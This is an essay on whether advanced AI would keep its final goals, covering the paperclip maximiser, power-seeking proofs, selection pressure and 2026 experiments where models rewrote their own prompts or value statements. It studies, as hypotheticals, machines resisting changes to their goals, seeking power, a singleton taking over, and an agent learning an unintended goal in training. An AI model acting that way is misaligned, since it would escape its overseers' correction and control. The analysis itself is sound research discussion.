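A machine may have reason to change its final goals so that others can trust it. Suppose a machine whose only final goal is to make paperclips can make 1,000 alone, and a partner offers help that would let it make 2,000 more. In return, the partner wants some work done next year, which would reduce the machine's output by 300 paperclips. The partner can't rely on an ordinary promise, because once the help has arrived, the machine could make 300 more paperclips by breaking its word. So the partner asks the machine to adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and to let the partner inspect its program to check. The machine makes 1,000 paperclips if it refuses and 1,000 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,700 if it agrees, so its original goal gives it a reason to adopt the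 new one.

By next year, the machine values keeping its promise as an end in itself, and it has the same reason to protect this new goal as it had to protect the old one. But it gains only the goal that its partner bargained for. It would still have no concern for people it had promised nothing, and it would have turned the offer down if keeping its promises had been likely to lose it more than 2,000 paperclips.

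An agent may also change its goal because others want it to. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip that it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, a mountain in Sweden. The maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and promptly becomes a conservationist. (Häggström notes that the example seems to fail for agents that follow functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice that is meant partly to protect them from this sort of blackmail.)

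A final goal can also refer to the agent's own goals. Someone whose final goal is to become compassionate has to acquire some new concerns to achieve it. Finally, storing a goal in full can take more resources than it is worth. For example, part of a machine's utility function might rank paperclips by colour. Storing this part uses resources that could make five paperclips, and there is one chance in 1,000 that it will ever affect a decision, with 1,000 paperclips at stake. It is worth one paperclip on average, so the machine should delete it.

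Bostrom's exceptions show that a perfectly rational agent can change its final goals, but they give little reason to expect the new goals to be better. The captor in Häggström's story happens to like ecosystems, but a captor that liked paperclips could have made the same threat to a conservationist. Unless the agent already wanted to become better, its new goals depend on what others offer or threaten and on how much memory its goals take up.

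### What counts as a paperclip

Comparing 1,000 paperclips with 10 assumes that the machine knows what a paperclip is. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) objects that what a goal means to an agent depends on how the agent understands the world, and that this understanding will change as the agent learns.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. By the end of Bostrom's story, the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have needed paperclips. Is an object still a paperclip if it looks like one but nobody could ever use it? The answer depends on difficult questions about what gives a word its meaning, and nobody can predict what a superhuman mind would decide. If it decided that useless objects don't count, it would have no reason to fill the universe with them.

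According to Totschnig, Petersen thought designers might get round this by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes instead of using the word "paperclip". Totschnig doubts that even this would fix the meaning permanently. Scientists define the metre by how far light travels in a vacuum in a tiny fraction of a second, so the definition depends on theories about light, vacuums and time that could turn out to be confused. Someone who received an order today involving phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, would face the same difficulty. They could conclude that nobody can carry out the order, or try to work out what whoever gave it would have wanted if they had known modern chemistry. Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice in interpreting old constitutions.

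An agent's ontology is the set of concepts in which it describes the world and its goals. Bostrom mentions in a footnote, citing a 2011 work by Peter de Blanc, that an agent whose ontology changes might rewrite its goal to carry it over into the new one. This can be hard. Suppose people who think the earth is flat build a machine to place lanterns as high up as possible, and the machine then discovers that the earth is a ball. "High up" could now mean far from the earth's centre, or far along the line that pointed upwards from the workshop where they built the machine. The two readings agree almost perfectly around the workshop. But on the opposite side of the world, a lantern on a mountain two kilometres high is two kilometres up on the first reading and about 12,700 kilometres below the workshop on the second.

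Most people would choose distance from the centre without hesitating, because they know that people hang a lantern high to light the ground around it. A machine that wanted only height, and didn't care about light, would have to decide some other way.

As Totschnig points out, Bostrom acknowledges in his 2014 book that an AI might go through something like scientific revolutions and find that its old ways of thinking about values were confused. Bostrom hopes that an essentially unchanging final value could still guide the AI, which would understand that value better as it learned. Totschnig thinks this hope is misplaced, because humans have held an enormous variety of worldviews and a superhuman AI's might be stranger than any of them.

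Totschnig is right that a goal's wording doesn't guarantee what a very different mind would do with it. But if a machine reinterprets its goal, the new interpretation need not be better for humans. A paperclip maximiser that decided to count only usable paperclips might also make paper and simple machines to clip it, and fill the universe with all three. If it decided that only humans can really use a paperclip, it might keep a few humans for that purpose.

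Totschnig also says that a machine that reinterprets its goal in this way decides for itself what its goal will be. This stretches the idea of autonomy. A postman who learns that the council has renumbered a street will take the letters to different doors, but he hasn't decided who should get them.

### Whether a goal needs a justification

Totschnig makes another argument, which he thinks nobody can dispute. A general intelligence, he says, would understand what goals are as well as what its own goals mean. It would know that a goal gets its authority from the value it is meant to serve and is irrelevant without one. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers have not settled where those values would come from. They might come from the world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. Totschnig argued in an earlier paper that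 on any of these views, we should expect a general AI to change its original goal.

Many goals can change when someone questions them. A woman whose employer tells her to count the bricks on a building site will ask what the count is for, and she will stop if the builders have cancelled the project. Counting the bricks was an instrumental goal, because she did it for the sake of something else. If she keeps asking what each thing is for, she will eventually reach something she wants for no further reason, perhaps her friends' happiness. Whatever a machine reaches in this way is its final goal, and Totschnig would have to show that it couldn't be making paperclips. The machine would itself have to want a justification for that goal, and knowing that people ask for justifications isn't enough.

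Totschnig's argument applies better to a system that engineers gave broadly human values and then ordered to make as many paperclips as possible. The system could compare the order with its values and decide that the order was bad. The goal would then depend on a value, as Totschnig says, but the system would have had that value from the start.

Totschnig describes his conclusion as good news, because nobody need fear a paperclip maximiser, and bad news, because nobody can hope to keep a superhuman AI under control. The good news is not very reassuring. People fear the paperclip maximiser because it would kill them for the sake of something else, and an AI with unpredictable values might do that too.

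### Planners that make mistakes

The computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) responded to Totschnig's paper in a commentary for the same journal, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*. She agrees that AI systems may well change their goals, but thinks this will happen mainly because they will be imperfect. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complicated as the world, so no machine can have one. A machine that would never knowingly change its utility function might still do so by accident. Real systems also may not always choose the action with the highest expected score. They might save time by taking the first option that is good enough, or prefer a small safe gain to a large risky one.

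Even a machine that did maximise expected paperclips might run the risk knowingly. Suppose an upgrade would raise its output from 1,000 paperclips to 1,050, with a 1% chance of garbling its goal so badly that it made only 10. The upgrade is worth 0.99 × 1,050 + 0.01 × 10, or about 1,040 paperclips, so the machine should accept it. If it goes on to accept 100 upgrades that each carry the same risk, the chance that its goal survives them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. It would probably lose its goal through a series of decisions that were all correct by the standard of that goal. (A careful machine would keep backups and test each upgrade first, which would reduce the risk but use up resources.)

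An error that garbles a goal is unlikely to improve it. Such errors could occasionally help, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

Dennis disagrees with Totschnig about autonomy. She imagines a system with the fixed goal of serving humanity, which makes paperclips while people need them and moves on to something else when there are enough. Many people would call this system fully autonomous, although its highest goal never changes. She adds that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state to reach rather than a quantity to maximise, so a machine can stop once it has made enough paperclips. She is also less pessimistic than Totschnig about control. An AI might be both autonomous and friendly if people could build in its values instead of leaving it to find its own, provided they could specify those values accurately.

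Dennis finds it hard to imagine something both superintelligent and as rigid about its goal as a paperclip maximiser, but she isn't convinced that her failure to imagine it proves anything about whether one could exist. Her caution seems right, because such a mind would be unlike any that people have met.

### Between fixed goals and a single destination

If learning can change a mind's goals, intelligence and goals are less separate than the graph with two axes suggests. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argues in an online essay, *The Obliqueness Thesis*, that orthogonality is a bad metaphor. Taylor calls the opposite view the Diagonality Thesis, which holds that final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases. It is Taylor's attempt to state an idea of the philosopher Nick Land.

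Taylor rejects this too. The standard theories of an ideal reasoner specify how it should update its beliefs and choose between gambles. They don't specify its utility function, or how probable it should initially consider claims that nobody can test, such as those about universes that can never affect ours. Two ideal reasoners could differ on both without either having made a mistake.

On Taylor's view, a mind's values are oblique to its intelligence, meaning that they depend partly on how intelligent it is but aren't settled by it. Taylor therefore rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that pursuing an odd goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. The lantern machine is a small example of how values might depend partly on intelligence. Once it knows that the earth is round, it can't simply keep its old idea of height, so learning has changed its goal.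 But what it has learned doesn't determine which new idea of height it should adopt.

Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves through the space of all possible goals as the AI revises it, and asks where the point could come to rest. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, it could rest almost anywhere. If every intelligent mind discovered and obeyed the same moral truth, there would be only one resting place. There could also be several, with the starting goal determining which one the AI reaches, much as the slope on which rain falls determines which lake it ends up in. In that case, the AI's designers would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but their choice of starting goal would matter a great deal.

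Between them, these arguments make it unsafe to assume that a superintelligence would keep its original goal for ever. It might reinterpret the goal, trade part of it away, give it up under threat or damage it by accident. None of these processes favours good goals over bad ones. To improve its goals, a mind needs a standard by which the new goal is better, and unless moral truth can supply one from outside, the standard has to come from something the mind already values. A father who cares about fairness may notice that he has been treating his daughters unequally, and change. A mind that cares only about paperclips can use its intelligence to discover better ways to make them, but it has no similar starting point for becoming kind. (Competition between self-improving systems might also favour some goals over others, for reasons that have nothing to do with reflection.)

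### Models that rewrote their own instructions

Two papers from 2026 describe experiments in which AI systems could edit statements of their own values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models from 2024 and 2025 tools to rewrite their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, held test conversations with a copy of itself that followed the draft, and then adopted the draft, rejected it, or declared that no further change would help.

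Stroganov used three sets of instructions. One asked the model to make itself happier, and another asked it to make itself better in whatever sense it chose. The third said, "There is no assigned goal," and let the model do anything with the tools, including nothing. Stroganov ran each model three times under each set, for a total of 54 runs. Most runs could have up to 20 versions.

The models differed greatly in whether they ever came to rest.

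| Model | Runs in which it declared itself finished (of 9) | Average number of versions | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 4% |

Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still didn't stop. About 30% of the distinct words in a typical new version were new, but the prompts stayed roughly the same length and said much the same thing. To test whether the changes mattered, Stroganov generated answers under an old version and its replacement and had the same model judge them blind. GPT-4o couldn't reliably tell the answers apart in any of its 20 comparisons. GPT-5.1 preferred the older version eight times and the newer one three times. A model can evidently rewrite its prompt many times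 without changing its behaviour, and can adopt a new version whose answers it rates lower in a blind comparison.

The stated values were much more alike. Stroganov sorted the values in the first and last prompts of every run, and found that clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs across all three sets of instructions combined. In the 18 runs where the models were free to choose their own aims, words related to honesty appeared in 63% of a run's prompts on average, words related to curiosity in 67%, and words related to helpfulness in 91%. The true rates may be lower, because the method also counts some unrelated words that contain the same letters. A search of these prompts for words about domination, manipulation and seeking power found none.

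Six models from four companies were free to choose any values and wrote down honesty and curiosity, but they seem mostly to have been describing values they already had. The result therefore may not support the idea that intelligence leads to good values. Their developers had already trained them to be honest and helpful assistants, and an empty system prompt doesn't undo that training. The shared values appeared in the first version the models wrote, before they had revised much. Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values directly, without letting them rewrite anything, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to those of any other model.

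The study provides little evidence about goal-content integrity either. The models could change only their instructions, not their trained networks, so a model that wrote "value deception" at the top of its prompt would still have had its trained habits. Stroganov stresses that the study measured the text of the prompts, not the models' behavior, and that three runs per condition is very few. The companies may also have added hidden instructions that influenced the results.

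A more revealing experiment would train a model to pursue a strange goal and then let it revise that training. By Bostrom's reasoning, the model would protect the goal, but by Totschnig's, a sufficiently general intelligence would question the goal's purpose and might drop it.

### Coding agents that could edit their values

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, came a little closer to this because they assigned the values themselves. Their agents used Claude Opus 5 to improve a computer program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Four groups of agents each read a different short statement of values at the start of every session. The statements were based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The one for openness told agents to prefer bold changes to safe tweaks, and the one for conservation told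 them to reuse proven approaches. Of two further groups, one got no statement and the other got an irrelevant text of similar length.

In the main experiments, the researchers restored the original statement before each session. In a follow-up, they let the agents edit their statements and carry the changes forward. The follow-up used one task, a programming contest problem that requires a program to draw a polygon meeting certain conditions. Each group had ten runs, and the average final scores were as follows.

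| Assigned values | Fixed | Editable |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Irrelevant text | 549,616 | 542,313 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When the agents could edit their values, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores shrank from about 60,000 points to about 20,000. Only the fall for openness and the rise for conservation were statistically significant. The scores converged, but that doesn't mean the agents' values did. In a preliminary reading, Liang and colleagues found that the edited statements tended to be several times their original length and that most had become very specific to the task. Agents that fill their statements with advice about polygons might score similarly whatever they started with, and might still give each other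 quite different advice.

These values were also closer to instrumental goals than to final ones. The agents' job was to write a better program, and a preference for bold changes is a view about how to do that. Bostrom would expect an agent to change such a preference, just as a paperclip maximiser might change its wire supplier. He would also expect the change to improve results, but overall it didn't. The agents had a clear standard of success and could freely rewrite their values to meet it, yet they averaged about 546,000 points across all six groups, compared with about 548,000 for agents that had to keep the values they were given. With this freedom, the conservation group gained about 25,000 points and the openness group lost about 15,000.

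## Whether competition would turn useful means into final goals

Nothing happened to the coding agents whose programs scored badly, but in a market or a war, weaker systems would lose customers and hardware to stronger ones. Goals that helped a system grow would then become more common, even if no system changed its goals. Some writers expect this process to determine what superintelligent machines want. They think the winners would value resources, survival and, above all, greater intelligence for their own sake, because these help an agent whatever else it wants.

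### Means that suit almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives" unless someone counteracted them. Bostrom, whose idea of instrumental convergence builds on Omohundro's, avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People can pursue a useful means without such an urge, as they do when they fill in a tax return.

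Besides survival and resources, Bostrom's list of widely useful means includes better technology and better reasoning. Both would help a machine whether its goal was to make paperclips, cure patients or calculate the digits of pi.

Even a modest goal can give a system reason to acquire a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the machine gives up nothing to get resources and has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop. Similarly, a superintelligence whose goals concerned only its home planet could still use material from distant stars to build defences around it.

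These reasons have limits. A machine with reliable expert advisers may not need to be clever itself, and rivals may already have taken everything within a latecomer's reach. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

Wanting something as a means is therefore different from having a new value. Suppose the paperclip machine has used up all other metal and no further thinking would help it make more paperclips. It would melt down its own computers, keeping only what it needed to finish the job. A machine that valued intelligence for its own sake would keep its computers and go on thinking, though the two machines might have behaved identically for a million years before that.

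### What a proof about power establishes

The philosopher Christian Tarsney tested part of this idea mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events and always takes the option with the highest expected utility. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's final goals, he treats its utility function as random. He assumes that every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something. He counts the agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes.

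For example, a diner must choose between a café that serves only soup and one that serves soup and salad. If we know nothing about her tastes, there is a 50% chance that she prefers salad and will choose the second café. Otherwise the cafés are equally good and she can toss a coin, so she has a 75% chance overall of choosing the second. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent with random preferences is more likely than not to choose an option that includes everything the alternative offers and something more. If the extra power improves the agent's prospects whatever it prefers, as a large sum of money might, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

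These results lend some support to claims about survival. A destroyed agent has only one prospect left, while a surviving agent could usually get the same result by doing nothing and also has other options. The same reasoning applies to free information, which an agent can always ignore.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because taking one option usually means giving up another. Suppose you have won a trip to one of four cities, to be chosen at random. Before the draw, you can either cross one city off the list, which gives each of the others a 1/3 chance, or pick a favourite, which gives it a 1/2 chance and each of the others 1/6. Someone who would enjoy every city but one should cross that city off, since this guarantees a good trip, while picking a favourite leaves a 1/6 chance of a bad one. Someone who would enjoy only one city should pick it, which raises the chance of a good trip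 from 1/3 to 1/2. So neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict which one a stranger will choose. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power would allow such predictions without some knowledge of the agent's goals.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is firmer when the agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, enough to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find this attractive, unless it already had excellent prospects or the attempt had very serious downsides. In a world with many agents, where none could hope for so much power, Tarsney thinks that knowing power is useful may help us relatively little in predicting what AI agents will do.

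He doesn't calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when the attempt is risky, or fully work out what would happen if it disliked seeking power. He also doesn't show that gaining power means taking it from others. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings, though they couldn't all have it if their wishes conflicted.

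Tarsney also assumes that the agent is certain its utility function will never change. His proofs therefore concern power as a means and don't support the idea that agents would come to want power for its own sake. He also doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

### Land's claim and the case from selection

Nick Land, whose idea Taylor tried to state as the Diagonality Thesis, thinks the distinction between useful means and final goals does not hold. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a 2017 post on Malcolm Pollack's blog, quotes Land's claim that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". On this view, the only real purposes are survival, efficiency, resources and creativity. Land adds that nature has never produced a final goal except "through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that a useful means grew in importance until creatures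 wanted it for its own sake.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the April 2026 essay that grants that a paperclip genius could exist, defends a version of this view. Its author, who posts as lumpenspace, also grants that no argument would persuade every possible mind. The case rests on which minds would last:

1. Powerful minds will arise in a world where systems improve themselves and compete.
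2. A general intelligence has no sealed vault for its goal. It understands the goal through concepts that change as it learns.
3. Keeping a narrow goal such as making paperclips therefore takes continual work.
4. A rival that directly wants more intelligence and more options avoids some of this work, so it has an advantage.
5. Over time, such rivals will tend to replace the paperclip makers.

In the third step, the machine has to learn enough science and strategy to win. It also has to keep its idea of a paperclip coherent through large changes in the categories it uses to describe the world, keep wanting paperclips after it learns that this desire was an accident of training, and refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. Meanwhile, it must fight off rivals that don't have these burdens.

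Lumpenspace singles out intelligence because it is useful in so many places. Claws and shells each help an animal in some environments, but intelligence can help it adapt to new ones. On this view, a machine that fills the solar system with paperclips has stopped improving, and better systems would eventually overrun it.

### How a small cost adds up

Suppose two populations of machines start out the same size. One wants intelligence for its own sake and grows by 5% a period. The other wants paperclips, which slows its growth slightly, to 4%. After 100 periods the first population is (1.05 ÷ 1.04)<sup>100</sup>, or about 2.6, times as large as the second. After 500 periods it is about 120 times as large, so a difference that hardly matters in one period has left it with over 99% of the machines.

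The example depends on three assumptions:

- Competition continues. The paperclip population is also growing, and after 500 periods it is about 330 million times its original size. Its small share of the total harms it only if both populations need the same limited resources.
- The cost lasts. If the paperclip machines removed their handicap after 100 periods and then grew by 5% as well, the ratio would stay at 2.6 to 1 for ever.
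- Goals are heritable, so that new machines want what the machines that made them wanted. If 1% of each population switched to the other's goal every period, the ratio would never rise above about 1.6 to 1.

Software might meet the condition about heredity better than animals do, because a program can copy itself exactly. But if paperclip maximisers check their copies carefully, they can avoid ever producing one that prefers intelligence, and the change in goals would then have to come from rivals that somebody else built.

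### Pursuing intelligence for the sake of paperclips

The growth example gives no reason why the paperclip machines are slower, but one obvious reason is that they spend resources on paperclips. A machine that could grow by 5% but spends a fifth of its income on them will grow by only 4%.

A patient paperclip maximiser would instead put all its resources into growth and research, expand by 5% a period, and make its paperclips after the competition ended, when it could make far more of them. Competition would remove the impatient machines but not the paperclip goal. Arbital's example of people whom aliens pay for each paperclip makes a similar point.

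Lumpenspace accepts that a paperclip maximiser could do science and hoard computing power "for now", but doubts that its motives would last as it learned and reflected. Some of the supposed disadvantages of having such a goal seem small, though. Every competitor has to learn physics, whatever it wants. And the machine need not care that its goal was an accident of training, just as parents who learn that evolution gave them their love for their children do not usually love them less.

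Changing concepts could put a machine that wanted paperclips at a real disadvantage, but they would also cause trouble for a machine that wanted intelligence, which may be harder to define than a paperclip. The second machine would have to decide whether a faster computer, a better theory or a thousand extra copies of itself counted as more intelligence, and a scientific discovery might change its answer.

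A narrow goal can even save effort. *orthogonality is expensive* points out that an agent with a specific goal needn't learn about irrelevant features of the world, and can exploit patterns that recur in its work. The paperclip maximiser could ignore poetry, which a machine that wanted to understand everything would have to study. Ignorance might harm the agent if a rival attacked in an unexpected way, so whether a narrow goal is an advantage overall depends on the environment, and nobody has measured this for AI systems.

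This is the most serious weakness in the argument, which depends on a lasting difference in growth that adds up over time. Land's view does have one advantage if the competition never ends. The patient machine would then never find a safe moment to start making paperclips, so it would always behave like a machine whose only goal was growth, and its final goal would make no difference to anyone else.

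### When one competitor wins

The competition might end early. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a superintelligence that has no significant rivals and can settle global policy by itself. If a machine with a strange goal became a singleton, it could prevent rivals from ever arising.

The timing of a takeover would matter a great deal. Suppose that in the growth example one machine, picked at random from both populations, seizes control of everything. The chance that it wants paperclips is about 28% after 100 periods but less than 1% after 500. The first machine capable of taking over might do so before selection has had much effect.

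Lumpenspace regards this as the best objection, but answers that a singleton would still have to repair itself, manage a solar system, watch for unfamiliar threats and control its own descendants. Intelligence would certainly help with these tasks, but that would only give a paperclip maximiser a reason to value it as a means. Selection could change the maximiser's goal only if its copies or parts wanted different things and competed with each other. Goal-content integrity gives it a strong reason to prevent this.

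A singleton might not keep control everywhere. A colony ten light-years away would wait twenty years for the answer to a question, and by then it might have developed its own plans. Bostrom notes that a singleton that doubted its own stability might avoid technologies that could help rebels. A cautious singleton might therefore stay closer to home, where it would make fewer paperclips but keep its goal safe.

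### Simple competitors

Competition does not always favor intelligence. A commenter under lumpenspace's essay points out that ants are enormously successful without being clever. If small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources, and could copy useful tricks from each other, huge numbers of simple and varied agents might beat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

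The reply holds for many contests between people and ants, but people have not got rid of ants. Thinking uses energy and time, so its benefits have to make up for what it uses. They often have, when discoveries such as farming or electricity opened up new resources. If a civilisation found every useful technology, further thought would bring in less. A spacecraft with just enough intelligence to copy itself might then spread faster than one that stopped to improve its theories.

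The arithmetic would then count against Land's view. If the simple copiers grew by 5% each period and the thinkers by 4%, the thinkers would have less than 1% of the total after 500 periods. The thinkers might still defend particular places or use simple machines as tools, so a mixture seems more likely than a complete victory for either, as on earth, where humans live alongside ants and bacteria. Competition tends to favour whatever spreads in the circumstances, which is only sometimes the more intelligent group.

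### Evidence that would count against the argument

Lumpenspace lists findings that would weaken the case:

- More capable models perfectly preserve the literal goals of their training through major changes of ontology.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with and don't drift towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that aim at intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.
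- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AI.
- A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act.

Committing to such a list is unusual and helpful, but some of the tests are too easy to pass. Models could fail to preserve their goals *perfectly* because the goals drift at random, which would not be evidence of movement towards intelligence. The last finding would also come too late to be of much use.

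The fairest test would be a contest between equally capable agents with different final goals. Researchers could let them compete for computing time over many generations and allow the winners to copy themselves. If agents that valued intelligence for itself beat agents that patiently pursued it as a means to something else, that would be good evidence for lumpenspace's view.

### What human evolution shows

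Humans are the best-known case in which selection produced a general intelligence, and people on both sides appeal to it.

Human evolution seems to fit Land's claim about nature well. Eating helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and people now enjoy good food for its own sake. The same goes for friendship and curiosity. Lumpenspace adds that intelligence changed human motives. Some of the resulting pursuits don't look much like a simple search for food and mates. A desire to explore the next valley eventually led to telescopes that map the early universe, and a desire for status led some people to spend their lives on chess.

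Evolution has no goals. When people say that eating was a means to reproduction, they are describing an effect that helped certain genes to spread, not a plan our ancestors had when they ate. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an online essay, overlooks this when it describes propagating our genes as an "underlying super goal" that our sense of morality blinds us to. People can want things that don't spread their genes, such as adopting a child, without being mistaken about what they really want.

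The human case therefore shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that want other things, but not that a mind will come to want the means to its goal instead of the goal itself. That does happen to some people, such as the miser who began saving for his old age and now can't bear to spend anything. But this change may come more from human habit than from intelligence, and a clever planner that wanted a comfortable old age would try to avoid it.

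Evolution did not make intelligence our highest goal. Most people would like to be cleverer, but few would give up their families for it, and many stop studying as soon as they can. A few hundred thousand years may be too short for the process to finish, but if so, we can't tell from the human record where it would end.

Human evolution may also tell us little about AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to using it as a model for how AI systems gain their abilities. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but what they learn is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of traits in the next generation. AI developers can save everything a network has learned and continue from there. Pope's argument is about abilities, but the difference matters for goals too. Developers can decide what to reward and which version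 to keep, so the values that spread among AI systems need not be the ones that would spread under natural selection.

### No reason to expect kindness

Even if a superintelligence is unlikely to have paperclips as its goal, the argument from selection is no reason to expect a better one. Lumpenspace says that love for humans doesn't follow from it, and that a real superintelligence might not care whether we survive. A machine that wanted only to become more intelligent could use the metal in our cities for computers.

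Lumpenspace is less gloomy about the future as a whole, and thinks that a universe without humans at its centre might still contain understanding and beauty, a view that may attract Land's followers. But even if selection did favour intelligence above everything else, nobody would be obliged to value it that way. Pollack argues in *Of Machines and Monkeys* that if nature supplies no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own, and he might choose to love his neighbour. He says he is "with the monkeys", in reply to Land's dismissal of such human concerns as "monkey business".

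Competition can favour friendliness when people do the selecting. Breeders produced dogs that get on with humans by choosing which animals to breed, and customers may reward AI companies whose systems are pleasant and useful. This selection works only while the systems depend on those customers, and it rewards a system for seeming friendly, whether or not the system cares about anyone.

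## How training gives AI models values nobody wrote down

Before customers choose between AI models, training has already put each model through a much faster kind of selection. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, compares the two. A market gradually drops products that people don't find useful, while training repeatedly adjusts a network's settings to strengthen whatever has just worked. To find out where a language model's values come from, we have to look at what it learns from predicting text and then at how rewards change it.

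### Values that come with the text

Heylighen argued in August 2026 that language models absorb human values together with human knowledge, because the same texts contain both. For example, writers would very often finish a sentence that begins "Killing innocent people is" with the word "evil". A model that predicts text well will do the same, although nobody gave it a rule about killing. Heylighen concludes that models give ethical answers by default and that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

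He applies this to paperclips. Someone asks a language model to design a factory that makes as many paperclips as possible, and the model happens to know a technique for turning living tissue into paperclips. Heylighen thinks it would still never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step in a factory plan. (He allows for one possible exception, which is that the model has read about Bostrom's paperclip maximiser.)

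Heylighen's deeper reason is the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine everything that might matter before it acts. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, so a game can go in 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, ways. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and chess is far simpler than running a factory. An intelligent system therefore has to ignore nearly all its options without examining them. Heylighen thinks values make this possible by acting as "relevance filters", as when a thirsty animal notices water and ignores the shape of the clouds. He thinks a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would never finish deliberating, because it would have to list everything that might get in its way, including hurricanes, termites and nesting birds, and then every way of dealing with each of them.

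Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because computers play it much better than people. The chess program Stockfish can't examine 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> games either. It looks some way ahead along promising lines and estimates how good the resulting positions are. The estimate works as a relevance filter, but only for winning at chess. Heylighen is right that intelligence needs a sense of what matters, but what matters depends on the goal.

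Heylighen could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that machines have learned to cope with ordinary life only by learning from human writing what is relevant. The second point is a fair description of language models. But a machine could learn from people which facts matter to a plan without coming to want what those people want, just as a burglar can notice the same things about a door as a locksmith but have a different aim.

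Learning to predict values is also different from holding them. Crime novels are full of plans for murder and theft, although Heylighen says training texts are highly unlikely to include such plans. A model that had absorbed only the values of respectable authors would be bad at predicting what a fictional criminal like Professor Moriarty says next, and training would correct it. Predicting text teaches a model what many kinds of people want, but it doesn't determine which of them the model will resemble when someone gives it a task.

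Heylighen says that language models have "acquired preferences" but lack "inherent values", because they have no body to keep alive and no drive to survive. He finds this reassuring because he thinks the wish to dominate comes from natural selection. The distinction may matter a great deal for whether a model can suffer, but it matters less for what the model does, just as a loan applicant is turned down just as firmly whether the clerk is following the rule book or dislikes the applicant.

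### Skill at earning almost any reward

Heylighen expects later training to strengthen the good values in the text, because people reward models for answers they approve of. But Dung pointed out that reinforcement learning can train skill at earning almost any reward, and he treats this as a working version of the orthogonality thesis. The reward function, the rule that scores each attempt, corresponds to the final goal, and skill at earning reward corresponds to intelligence. In practice, rewards can't be too rare. A program rewarded only for proving a famous theorem, and not for partial progress, would probably never earn a reward and so would have nothing to learn from.

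He left open whether this also works for general ability. Perhaps no silly reward could teach a system to run a hospital, because a system becomes that capable only if its rewards cover much of what people care about. Very broad ability would then put some limit on a system's goals. But language models may be an exception, because they get most of their general knowledge from text. The rewards that come afterwards don't have to teach them what a hospital is, and need only change how they use that knowledge.

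Dung also suggests that the reward function determines the system's final goal, at least in the thin sense that having a goal means behaving in a certain pattern. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a system can earn full reward while pursuing something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right instead.

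During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Over 1,000 such levels, a program whose goal was to get the coin would collect 1,000 coins, and so would a program whose only goal was to run to the right. Training uses only the scores, which are the same for both programs, so the network learns whichever goal is easier to pick up. If somebody then puts the coin in the middle of a level, the program still jumps over the obstacles but runs past the coin, because it is using its skill for a goal that nobody chose.

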